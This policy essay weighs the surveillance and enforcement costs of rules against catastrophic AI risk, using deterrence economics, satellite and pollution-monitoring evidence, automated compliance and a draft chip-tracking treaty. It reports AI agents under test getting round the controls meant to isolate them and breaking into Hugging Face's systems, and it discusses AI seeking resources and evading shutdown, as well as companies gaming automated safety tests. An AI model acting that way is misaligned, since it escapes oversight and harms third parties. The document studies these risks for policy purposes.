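# Surveillance, liberty and the cost of enforcing rules against catastrophic AI risk

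## The risks in question and why rules against them need detection

Rules against catastrophic AI risk are laws, treaties or licence conditions that forbid people to build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems capable of irreversible harm on a global scale. To enforce such a rule, an authority has to find out who is breaking it. That requires surveillance, the systematic collection of information about people or organisations to detect or influence what they do. Most areas of law involve some tradeoff between safety and privacy. The tradeoff is sharper here because a single undetected violation might cause a catastrophe, and because the advances in computing that create the danger also make it cheaper to watch people.

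### Runaway AI and uploads

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An existential risk threatens human extinction.

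AI could lead to disaster slowly or quickly. In the slow case, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer replace those systems. In the fast case, the systems suddenly become far more numerous or capable. For instance, an AI that is good at AI research might design a better successor, which then designs an even better one, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. Neither case requires malice. Extra resources and protection against shutdown help with almost any goal, so a system with an ordinary goal may copy itself or break into other computers to achieve it.

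A runaway AI is an AI system that gains so much capability or so many resources that humans cannot correct or stop it. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses "rogue AIs" for dangerous and powerful systems that would carry out harmful goals whether or not any human intended the outcome. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. A United Nations scientific panel prefers "loss of control", meaning that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. "Runaway" is close in meaning to the panel's term and does not imply a motive.

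Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In 2023, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, publicly disagreed. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss earlier sceptics, some of whom thought AGI too remote to worry about, while others saw no reason why a machine would act against people. Anyone who puts the danger near zero will find even light enforcement too burdensome. The question of how much enforcement to accept matters to people who think the danger likely enough to justify a ban or a licence.

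A second group of rules would concern uploads. An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is a working computer copy of a particular human brain. Nobody has made one. If someone did, the owner of the hardware could copy it, edit it, or run it much faster than a biological brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider a research team that uploads itself and runs at great speed, which would give it much more time to work on AI safety and possibly tremendous power. They also describe a thief who seizes the machine running an upload and replaces the upload with a copy of a mind loyal to the thief. Violations of rules about who may copy a mind, or what an owner may do to the copies, would happen inside a computer, where no neighbour or passer-by could notice them.

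AI systems and uploads both need compute, the computing power used to train or run them. Engineers measure the total for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Compute matters to enforcement because the hardware that provides it, unlike an idea, takes up space and draws electricity.

### Why punishment comes too late

Most criminal law is enforced after the crime. The police seldom stop a burglary in progress. They look for the burglar afterwards, a court sentences him, and the prospect of a sentence deters some other would-be burglars. Society tolerates the burglaries that still happen.

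Punishment cannot undo an irreversible catastrophe, and there may be nobody left to impose it. Even if no such catastrophe occurs, the offender may be too powerful to punish. In an outline of a paper on AI arms races, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Other states can punish a government that breaks a nuclear treaty, since one more nuclear power does not overwhelm them. But a government that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be many technological generations ahead of its rivals within months, and could then withstand any sanctions they imposed.

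A penalty for causing a catastrophe also will not deter a developer who is sure that his system is safe, because he does not expect to cause one. Shulman and Armstrong expect the states most optimistic about the risk to be the most likely to lead a race.

Legislators can get round this last difficulty by punishing the preparation. Drunk driving, for example, is an offence whether or not the driver hits anyone. A law could likewise make it a crime to start a forbidden training run, however the run turns out, and the threat of punishment would deter some people. But it would deter them only if they expected the authority to find the run while it could still prosecute them, so the law would still depend on early detection.

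Interdiction means stopping a violation before it does harm, rather than punishing it afterwards. Once the first sign of a violation is visible, the authority must notice it, check the alarm and act before the point of no return. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an analysis of how states might verify an agreement on AI, treats as an open question whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

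The length of that interval is disputed. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish a soft takeoff, in which AI overtakes people slowly enough for them to keep responding, from a hard takeoff, in which an AI system takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. Periodic inspections might be enough in a soft takeoff, but in a hard one, an inspection a few months late could be too late to help. The survey also describes a soft takeoff that lulls everyone for ten years until a hardware breakthrough turns it hard, so a slow start is weak evidence that slow detection will be enough.

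The authority would also have to catch nearly every violator. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a solution has to ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. Suppose that twenty groups attempt a forbidden project and that the detection probability, the chance that the authority notices a given violation, is 95 per cent for each group, independently of the rest. The chance that it notices all twenty is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. A 95 per cent detection rate would be excellent for burglaries, but here it would more likely than not let at least one project through, though not every such project would end in disaster.

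An authority can usually raise the detection probability by watching more people more closely, but this raises the enforcement cost. This cost covers everything it takes to make a rule hold: detecting violations, checking alarms, stopping violators, and the burden on those who comply. That burden is easy to leave out of a budget because it does not fall on the state. It includes researchers' hours of paperwork and the loss of privacy for people who have broken no rule.

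### Where the question came from

The idea that AI might lower this cost goes back at least to Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. Shulman, who worked at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, was writing about software at least as capable as skilled humans, either designed from scratch or made by emulating human brains. Such software might design its successors so fast that people would have no time to deliberate or supervise. Several authors had called for regulation to slow the process down. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat regulation, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. Shulman examined how far that comparison holds.

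Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument that governments might more easily ensure that nobody was developing more advanced AI if they used narrow AI and early forms of AGI to analyse the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping. A government that records everybody's calls cannot hire enough people to listen to them, but it might be able to run enough software to analyse them. Shulman also suggested that machines could serve as treaty inspectors.

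His outline with Armstrong focuses more on the obstacles. Nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, whereas AI research requires skilled people and computing hardware, both of which are also employed in harmless work all over the world. Shulman and Armstrong write that verifying an agreement would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout the participating states. They too think that early AI systems might make the task tractable, if those systems gave some powers a decisive advantage and those powers used it to enforce safety rules on everyone else. This solution relies on domination and assumes that the early systems do not cause the catastrophe themselves.

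In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy call large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and think it unlikely that political opinion would support a far-reaching network for the sake of AI risk alone. They think the need for such a network depends on how easily a group could develop AGI in secret. Some of the writers they review hold that AGI would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Sotala and Yampolskiy respond that cutting-edge research tends to require major investment, which less elaborate surveillance might plausibly detect.

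Sotala and Yampolskiy also expected surveillance to spread for other reasons, and thought that the policing of AI might take advantage of it. Several of the proposals they collected were meant to make widespread surveillance bearable. One is "sousveillance", in which private individuals record the authorities. Another comes from the philosopher Mark Walker, who argued that people would widely sabotage a system that violated their privacy too much, and suggested that cameras could automatically edit out people while leaving in bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not believe this would work, since researchers have repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data.

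The survey also includes an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-author Joel Pitt that there is no clear line between narrow AI and AGI, and that attempts to draw one have failed. This problem would remain even if surveillance had no drawbacks, because an analyst with access to every message in a country would still need to know what to look for. Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that governments would regulate such a profitable technology because of speculative long-term risks, unless an "AGI Sputnik" first made the possibility of AGI evident to the public. They feared that human-level AI might then arrive before diplomats could finish negotiating a treaty.

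Events in 2026 have made the question practical, whether or not they amount to that moment. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the alert that exposed the agents' activity came on 19 July, eight days after they first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. In the same month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,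 said that he had discussed a need to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that a laboratory that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage. A company that slows down therefore wants to know that its rivals are doing the same, which requires someone to be able to check.

### Companies, equipment, populations

Surveillance for AI safety can mean placing an auditor in the offices of a large AI company, keeping a register of advanced chips or using a computer to read everyone's messages. People who argue about it often have different forms in mind, and an argument for or against one may not apply to the others.

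The narrowest approach is to watch a few companies. As long as only a handful of firms can train the most advanced systems, an authority can require them to report what they do, send inspectors, and protect employees who disclose violations. American states have begun to legislate at this level. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three such laws cited the summer's hacking incidents as a warning in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The burden falls mainly on organisations that know they are being watched and can hire lawyers to contest it, though their staff bear some of it too. This approach misses any developer the authority isn't watching, such as a secret military programme or an unknown new firm.

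Watching a class of equipment closes part of that gap, and nuclear inspection is the usual model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a system in which states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. International inspectors regularly check these declarations by taking measurements on site, verifying the layout of facilities and keeping them under surveillance. To find undeclared facilities, the inspectors analyse their own limited information and receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, so even this system relies partly on spies and satellites. For AI, inspectors would watch specialised chips and the data centres that house them. A law could then set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a duty or a ban applies to the user. Inspectors would need to know little about anyone's private life, but they may also learn little about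 what the machines are doing, since the same hardware serves harmless work and companies rent out computing power by the hour to customers who own none of it.

Watching the whole population means collecting information about everyone because anyone might be breaking the rules. Shulman's suggestion about wiretaps involves this kind of surveillance, and so does the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future technology may let small groups devastate civilisation unless states can watch everyone. Nearly everyone watched would be innocent, and most would have nothing to do with AI. The case for such a system depends on small groups with ordinary means becoming able to carry out dangerous projects.

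The equipment an authority has to monitor depends on what a dangerous project requires. If it takes a data centre, inspectors can watch data centres. If cheaper hardware and better methods reduce the requirement to a rack of servers, and later to a few home computers, inspectors will have to watch equipment that ordinary households own, and inspection will become surveillance of the population.

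## How cheaper detection changes the cost of enforcing a rule

Since the 1960s, economists have studied how much a society should spend on catching people who break its rules. They had burglary, speeding and tax evasion in mind, but their models also help show what changes when one missed offence could be a catastrophe, and which costs of enforcement can be reduced by better technology.

### When a penalty deters

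The standard model comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. In this account, criminals have the same basic motives as other people but face different benefits and costs.

In the simplest version, G is what the offender gains, p is the probability that the authorities catch and convict him, and f is the penalty, expressed in money. He keeps the gain either way and pays the penalty only if convicted, so his average net gain is G − pf. He complies when pf is greater than G. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction has an expected cost of $100, so it deters someone who stands to gain $80 but not someone who stands to gain $150.

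This version treats people as indifferent to risk, but Becker's full model also covers people who like or dislike it. People who like risk respond more to a rise in p than to an equal percentage rise in f, while people who dislike risk respond more to the rise in f. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes, using data from American states, which usually found a larger effect for p. Many judges had long believed that the certainty of detection deters more than the severity of punishment.

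In the simple version of Becker's model, deterrence depends only on the chance of punishment, p, multiplied by the size of the fine, f. An authority can therefore halve p, double f and deter as many people as before. This saves money, because catching people requires police officers, judges and juries, while a larger fine costs almost nothing extra to impose. At the extreme, the authority would catch hardly anyone and impose ruinous fines on the few it convicted. Becker thinks this reasoning may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of capture.

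Penalties cannot rise without limit. Becker notes that juries may refuse to convict when the sentence is very high. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974), a 1970 essay that builds on Becker's, adds that heavy penalties for small offences remove the reason to avoid large ones. If the penalty for a minor assault is death, an attacker risks no further punishment by committing murder.

### How much enforcement is worth paying for

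Becker asks "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished". To answer, he adds up what offences cost society and looks for the values of p and f that make the total as small as possible. The total is

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

where O is the number of offences. D(O) is the damage they do, minus whatever the offenders gain. C(p, O) is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the social cost of the punishments themselves. A fine merely moves money from one person to another, so b is about zero. For imprisonment b is greater than one, because other people have to pay for the guards and the buildings on top of what the prisoner loses.

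Stigler turns this into a rule for spending. Society should increase the enforcement budget until another dollar would do no more good there than elsewhere. For most laws, that point comes long before everyone complies. A state could hire enough police officers to identify almost every speeding car, but few people would want to pay for them. Stigler expected spending to approach the level needed to catch almost every offender only for crimes "of enormous importance".

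Becker's model likewise implies that the probability of conviction (p) and the severity of punishment (f) should both be higher for offences that do more damage. His American figures for 1960, which he warns contain a large error, fit this pattern. Convictions came to about 58 per cent of known murders and 11 per cent of known larcenies, and murderers served much longer sentences. Even the conviction rate for murder was far below what a rule against a global catastrophe would need.

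Stigler counts what innocent people spend on defending themselves as a cost of enforcement, along with police salaries and the cost of complying. He complains that enforcement agencies do not fully account for the costs other people bear. Convicting the innocent also encourages crime, because someone the state may punish anyway has less to lose by offending. An AI inspectorate that regularly shut down harmless laboratories would give every laboratory less reason to obey it.

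Becker also considered improvements in technologies such as fingerprinting, wiretapping and computers, which make it cheaper to raise p. That is a reason to raise it, but the same improvements make each offence cheaper to deal with, so it may be worth tolerating a few more offences. The best value of p may therefore rise or fall. The best value of f falls either way, and Becker suggests this may be why punishments became milder as policing improved.

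### Why catastrophic risk pushes detection towards certainty

A court can take at most an offender's property, his freedom and, in some countries, his life. If he values his gain more than all of these and keeps it after his conviction, even certain punishment will not deter him. An AI developer might well be in this position. Someone who is willing to risk everyone's death, including his own, has already accepted a chance of losing as much as any court could take. A developer who is sure that his system is safe sees no such risk, so the penalty has to outweigh everything he hopes to gain.

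Interdiction deters better than punishment alone because it also takes away the developer's gain. To adapt Becker's formula to this case, let p now be the probability that the authority stops the project in time and punishes the developer. He gets the gain G with probability 1 − p and suffers the penalty F with probability p, so he complies when p is greater than G/(G + F). If he values success as much as he fears the penalty, p only has to exceed 50 per cent. If he values it 99 times as much, p has to exceed 99 per cent, and if 999 times, 99.9 per cent. A fanatic may go ahead whatever the odds, and then the authority can rely only on stopping him.

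Stigler's spending rule supports the same conclusion. Suppose that one group a year attempts a forbidden project, and that every completed project would kill ten million people. Stopping 99.9 per cent of attempts instead of 99 per cent would then save an average of 90,000 lives a year. If only one completed project in a hundred would kill that many people, the average falls to 900. Either figure could justify a large budget, but the budgets would differ, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much the last fraction of a per cent is worth.

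The need for near-certainty grows when attempts recur. In Stigler's formula for repeated offences, if the police have a probability p of catching a burglar each time, the chance that they catch him at least once in n burglaries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches certainty as n grows. With catastrophic violations, repeated attempts instead make the authority more likely to fail at least once, as in the earlier example of twenty groups. If the authority stops each attempt with probability s, the chance that at least one succeeds in n attempts is 1 − s^n. The table gives this chance over 50 years.

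| Share of attempts stopped | One attempt a year | Ten attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 39% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.5% | 5% |

With one attempt a year, the authority would have to stop about 99.98 per cent of attempts to keep the fifty-year risk down to 1 per cent. If the number of attempts grows tenfold, the authority must become ten times less likely to fail just to keep the risk about the same. The number of people able to try therefore matters a great deal. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, that measures which decentralise the AI industry may make enforcement harder. The right-hand column shows one way this could happen.

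These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. In practice, inspectors learn from the attempts they stop, and violators learn from each other's mistakes. Failures may also cluster. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitoring system has a flaw that lets every attempt through, and it otherwise works perfectly, the chance of at least one success in 50 years is only 1 per cent, but if the flaw exists, all 50 attempts will succeed. The table gives a rough idea of how demanding the task is and is not a forecast.

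### Evidence from forests, air and banks

Brazil's campaign against illegal logging and land clearance is among the best-studied cases of cheaper detection. Until the early 2000s, the federal environmental police, Ibama, relied on its own intelligence and anonymous hotline tips to find clearings in an area nearly half the size of continental Europe. Officers could also search by helicopter, but helicopters had a short range and using them was dangerous. Under an action plan launched in 2004, the government began to use DETER, a system that compares satellite images and issues alerts with the coordinates of new clearings. Fast alerts mattered because Brazilian law allows heavier penalties when officers catch offenders in the act.

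Clearing rates fell by nearly 85 per cent in less than a decade, but Brazil introduced other policies in the same period. Simply comparing municipalities would also mislead, since officers go where deforestation is worst. In *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023) avoided this problem by using differences in cloud cover. Clouds block the satellites' view, so a cloudy municipality gets fewer alerts and fewer visits from officers, regardless of how much its farmers want to clear. They followed Amazon municipalities from 2006 to 2016, using the number of fines to measure enforcement and allowing for the direct effects of weather and lasting differences between places. They estimate that increasing monitoring and enforcement by half reduces deforestation in a municipality by 25 per cent.

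Assunção, Gandour and Rocha also found no evidence that offenders had moved to neighbouring areas, in the 2019 working-paper version of *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*. They could not tell why enforcement worked. The alerts may have convinced people that they would probably be caught, or officers may have put offenders out of business by taking their equipment.

This is good evidence that remote sensing can improve compliance with a rule in a vast territory with weak institutions, but it is weaker evidence about AI. A 25 per cent reduction is a real success when the harm grows with every hectare, whereas a 25 per cent reduction in forbidden AI projects would leave most of the danger in place. Enforcement is also easier in the Amazon because people clear the forest to use or claim the land, so they are often still there when Ibama's officers arrive. A developer can copy a finished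 AI model to another country in the time it takes officers to drive to the data centre.

China's automated air-pollution monitors also made pollution reports more honest. Local officials, who had an interest in showing clean air, used to help collect the readings. The government then installed stations that send in their measurements automatically. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after automation. Reported concentrations of PM10, a class of fine airborne particles, rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher. The air had not suddenly become dirtier, so officials had apparently been understating the pollution. People also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the change.

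The comparison is about reporting, so it does not show that factories emitted less as a result. But it reveals a common problem. According to *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, an article from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, companies commonly give regulators inaccurate or outdated data, and many agencies lack the resources to pursue them. If AI companies report their own training runs, an instrument they cannot adjust may be more useful than additional forms.

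Authorities enforcing the rules against money laundering can have plenty of data, yet people still disagree about whether enforcement works. Banks in most countries have to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the state. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that this effort affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover from criminals.

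Both of Pol's comparisons are open to dispute. The first depends on how much money criminals make, which nobody knows precisely. The second assumes that recovered money is the system's main benefit, but bank records also help to convict people of other crimes, and some criminals may give up a scheme because they cannot move the proceeds. If the rules deterred everyone, the authorities would recover nothing and the policy would look like a complete failure. Recoveries alone therefore cannot settle how large the benefits are, though these objections do not show that they are large. Deterrence is hard to measure without something like the Amazon's clouds.

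*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that complying with financial crime rules in the United States and Canada costs $61 billion. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells services to the companies that have to comply. The paper also quotes a 2015 article reporting that HSBC was spending $750 million to $800 million a year on compliance, equal to a quarter of the operating budget of its entire American business.

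Stigler noted in 1970 that agencies tend to report how busy they are. The US Federal Trade Commission reported inspecting 12,625 plants in one year to check the labels on furs and textiles, and settling 213 cases. Nobody could tell from these figures whether it should have inspected twice as many plants or half as many. The question would be even harder to answer for an AI inspectorate. If it reported how many alarms it had investigated and no catastrophe occurred, the public could not easily tell whether it had prevented one.

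### Costs that fall and costs that may not

Technology has cut the cost of some parts of enforcement much more than others, most clearly sensing. One satellite system can cover the whole Brazilian Amazon, and a computer can log its own activity at little extra cost. Sorting has also become cheaper, because software can now read documents, compare images and pick out unusual transactions. In the 1960s, according to a presidential commission that Becker cites, wages and salaries made up 85 to 90 per cent of American police costs. To the extent that police were paid to look and listen, machines can take over much of their work.

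Someone still has to check each alert. Suppose that companies in a country start 100,000 large computing jobs a year and that one of them breaks the rules. Software that wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful jobs will produce about 1,000 false alarms. If each investigation costs $10,000, the authority will spend about $10 million a year investigating innocent companies, however cheap the software is. It can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but the software is then more likely to miss the forbidden job. AI may also make investigations cheaper, for instance by comparing a company's records with its electricity use. The authority would then have to trust one AI system to correct the errors of another, and two systems built in similar ways may make the same errors.

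Even a correct accusation must be proved in court, with evidence that the defence can examine and the accused is entitled to answer. In a case about a forbidden training run, experts may have to explain what a program was meant to do, while its owner insists that it was for weather forecasting. Software can help both sides prepare, but it does not shorten the time that the law gives the accused to respond.

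Someone still has to act on a violation once it is detected. Brazilian officers had to travel to the clearing after the satellite had found it. Assunção and colleagues note in the working paper that the federal government's original 2020 budget proposed to cut support for environmental monitoring and enforcement by up to half. Satellite alerts will prevent little deforestation if the agency receiving them cannot respond. OpenAI's staff also had an early warning weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the break-in still happened.

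The weak stages of enforcement limit what better sensing can achieve. If an authority notices 99 per cent of violations, correctly confirms 99 per cent of those and stops 99 per cent of the confirmed ones in time, it stops 97 per cent overall. If new sensors alone raise the detection probability to 99.9 per cent, the overall figure rises to just under 98 per cent. With one attempt a year, the chance of at least one violation succeeding in 50 years falls from 78 to 65 per cent. If confirming and stopping violations never failed, the same tenfold reduction in missed violations would cut that chance from 39 to 5 per cent.

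### Making it cheaper to comply

Compliance is most burdensome for small firms. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), Frazier gives the example of a start-up that spends about $55,000 a month in total and has to pay outside lawyers about $5,000 to update its privacy policy. A large company with hundreds of lawyers would hardly notice the bill. For this reason, many proposed AI laws apply only above a compute threshold, which roughly separates rich developers from poor ones. But a threshold only directs the cost towards companies that can afford it.

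O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI can make safety rules cheaper to follow, an approach they call automated compliance. A company would use AI systems to test its models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write the reports required by law and answer the regulator's questions. If these systems become good enough, meeting a given safety standard will cost less, and strict rules will conflict less with rapid innovation. The two disagree about how much regulation AI needs in general, so the proposal is partly an attempt to find something that both sides of that debate could accept.

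They do not expect the cost to disappear. An AI system that works only through a computer cannot guard the door of a data centre. Software also cannot satisfy a rule that requires safety tests in which people try to trick a model into misbehaving. And if the law requires a developer to hold back a model for six months so that others can prepare, automation cannot shorten the wait.

Timing is also a problem because a law passed today applies before the cheap tools exist. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays the start of a rule until companies can comply with it cheaply. Their example is a rule against exporting an AI model without permission if it took more than $10 million of compute to train and makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Companies now rely heavily on human experts to test for this effect, which may be too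 expensive for a small firm.

The ban would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to be available to every affected firm on fair terms, cost no more than $10,000 per model and produce a summary that a person could review. It could wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of models outside the ban and wrongly clear no more than 1 per cent of models inside it. These numbers are placeholders for a legislature to change. Such a clause would limit the cost for every firm, whereas a compute threshold exempts only the smaller ones. Software companies would also know that there will be customers for such a test.

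A harmful ability may arrive before the test for it does. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this, and say that the value of a trigger depends on whether legislators are more afraid of acting too early or too late. For a rule against catastrophe, acting late could defeat the purpose, since the law would not be in force while nobody could reliably recognise a dangerous model. A trigger seems better suited to rules whose failure would cause serious but reversible harm. Even a low permitted error rate could let a dangerous model through. If fifty dangerous models went through a test that missed 1 per cent of such models, the chance of missing at least one would be about 39 per cent. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that a malicious developer could use the test to train a model until it became good at engineering pathogens.

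It is uncertain how soon the tools will be ready. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, agree that companies will need algorithms to comply at the necessary speed and scale, but add that researchers have not yet specified exactly how they should work.

Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed O'Keefe and Frazier for the podcast, raised another objection, based on Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure). Companies might train their models to pass the automated test without making them any safer. Frazier replied that they would have little reason to, since the tools would do paperwork in the background and nobody would reward a company for its results. That answer is fair for routine reports but less convincing for a test that decides whether a company may release a model, because the company would have a strong incentive to pass.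 The written proposal also suggests that regulators might inspect firms with approved tools less often, or presume that they had obeyed the law. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny these benefits to firms that mislead the software, but the regulator would first have to discover the deception while making fewer inspections.

### Why total spending may still rise

Cheaper detection does not necessarily reduce what an authority spends on it. Suppose that checking one computing job costs $100 and the authority can afford a million checks a year, spending $100 million. If the price falls to $10, the same checks would cost $10 million. But if the authority decides that 20 million checks are now worthwhile, its spending would double to $200 million. Stigler's rule allows for this, since a cheaper check is worth making where an expensive one was not. The effect is likely to be strong for catastrophic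 risks, where stopping even a few more attempts in a thousand has great value.

The agency's incentives also favor more checking. Cheaper sensors let it run more checks on the same budget, but each additional check can still produce a false alarm and take up an innocent person's time. If the agency watched individuals as well as companies, its accounts would also leave out the loss of privacy and of the useful disobedience that imperfect enforcement allows.

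Cheaper compliance can also extend the rules to more developers. In the podcast, Rozenshtein raised the possibility of regulating every AI developer instead of only the largest. Frazier answered that if AI made compliance free or nearly free, there would be no reason not to. Thousands of small firms that now fall below the thresholds would then report to the state, and someone would have to assess which reports were credible.

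## What would have to be watched to stop a dangerous AI project

The burden of enforcing a ban on dangerous AI depends on how many people and things the authority has to watch. To train a leading AI model, a developer needs thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them, as much electricity as a town uses, and people with rare skills. A single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while millions of people know the basics of AI, so the authority would have far fewer people to watch if it monitored chip production rather than knowledge of AI.

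In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would cover the whole chain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, and want governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far above human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

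### What the draft treaty would forbid

The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Its main limits apply to training, in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer would have to show the treaty's technical body all the code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

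These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose low limits because they would rather stop too early than too late. Others who want a treaty prefer different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that name a level at which training becomes illegal range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

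To make the limits enforceable, governments would register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Larger clusters would have to be kept in declared buildings that inspectors could enter, though the owners could keep the chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which supervision begins, and two years to perform 10^24, the level of the ban. A small group with an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the first level but would find it impractical to reach the second.

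The treaty would have no end date. According to the proposal, which suggests some conditions for lifting the halt, it might have to last for decades. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign the treaty, so they also describe six stages countries might go through. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and start tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods, and in the fourth the treaty would take effect. Countries would spend the fifth stage working out how to make superintelligence safe and the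 sixth putting the solutions into practice.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Chip production is the easiest point to watch because so few companies take part. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips require. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines those plants use. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these sites could record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre. They would rarely disturb anyone else, since AI chips are easy to tell apart from the phone chips made in the same factories. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. But China's own chip industry is growing, so there will probably be more sites to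 watch.

Inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch's public catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of them, although Epoch was looking only for large sites. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

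Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100 chips need. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings, so detection is much less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment, and having inspectors compare each building with its plans, as they do at nuclear sites. Even so, a determined state can conceal a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000 H100s.

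Inspectors can also use electricity records to find candidate sites. One H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a data centre runs day and night, so a constant demand of 10 MW stands out in a utility company's records. Aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand, though, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency sites. Inspectors would still have to visit to tell them apart. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. A factory's electricity records are less intrusive than most intelligence, but such records would reveal far more about private life if the authority had to look for one or two chips in a house.

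The treaty would require the largest clusters to be registered first. The table compares this timetable with the time each cluster would need to perform 10^24 operations, assuming the chips run at half their top speed.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the 10^24 limit | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
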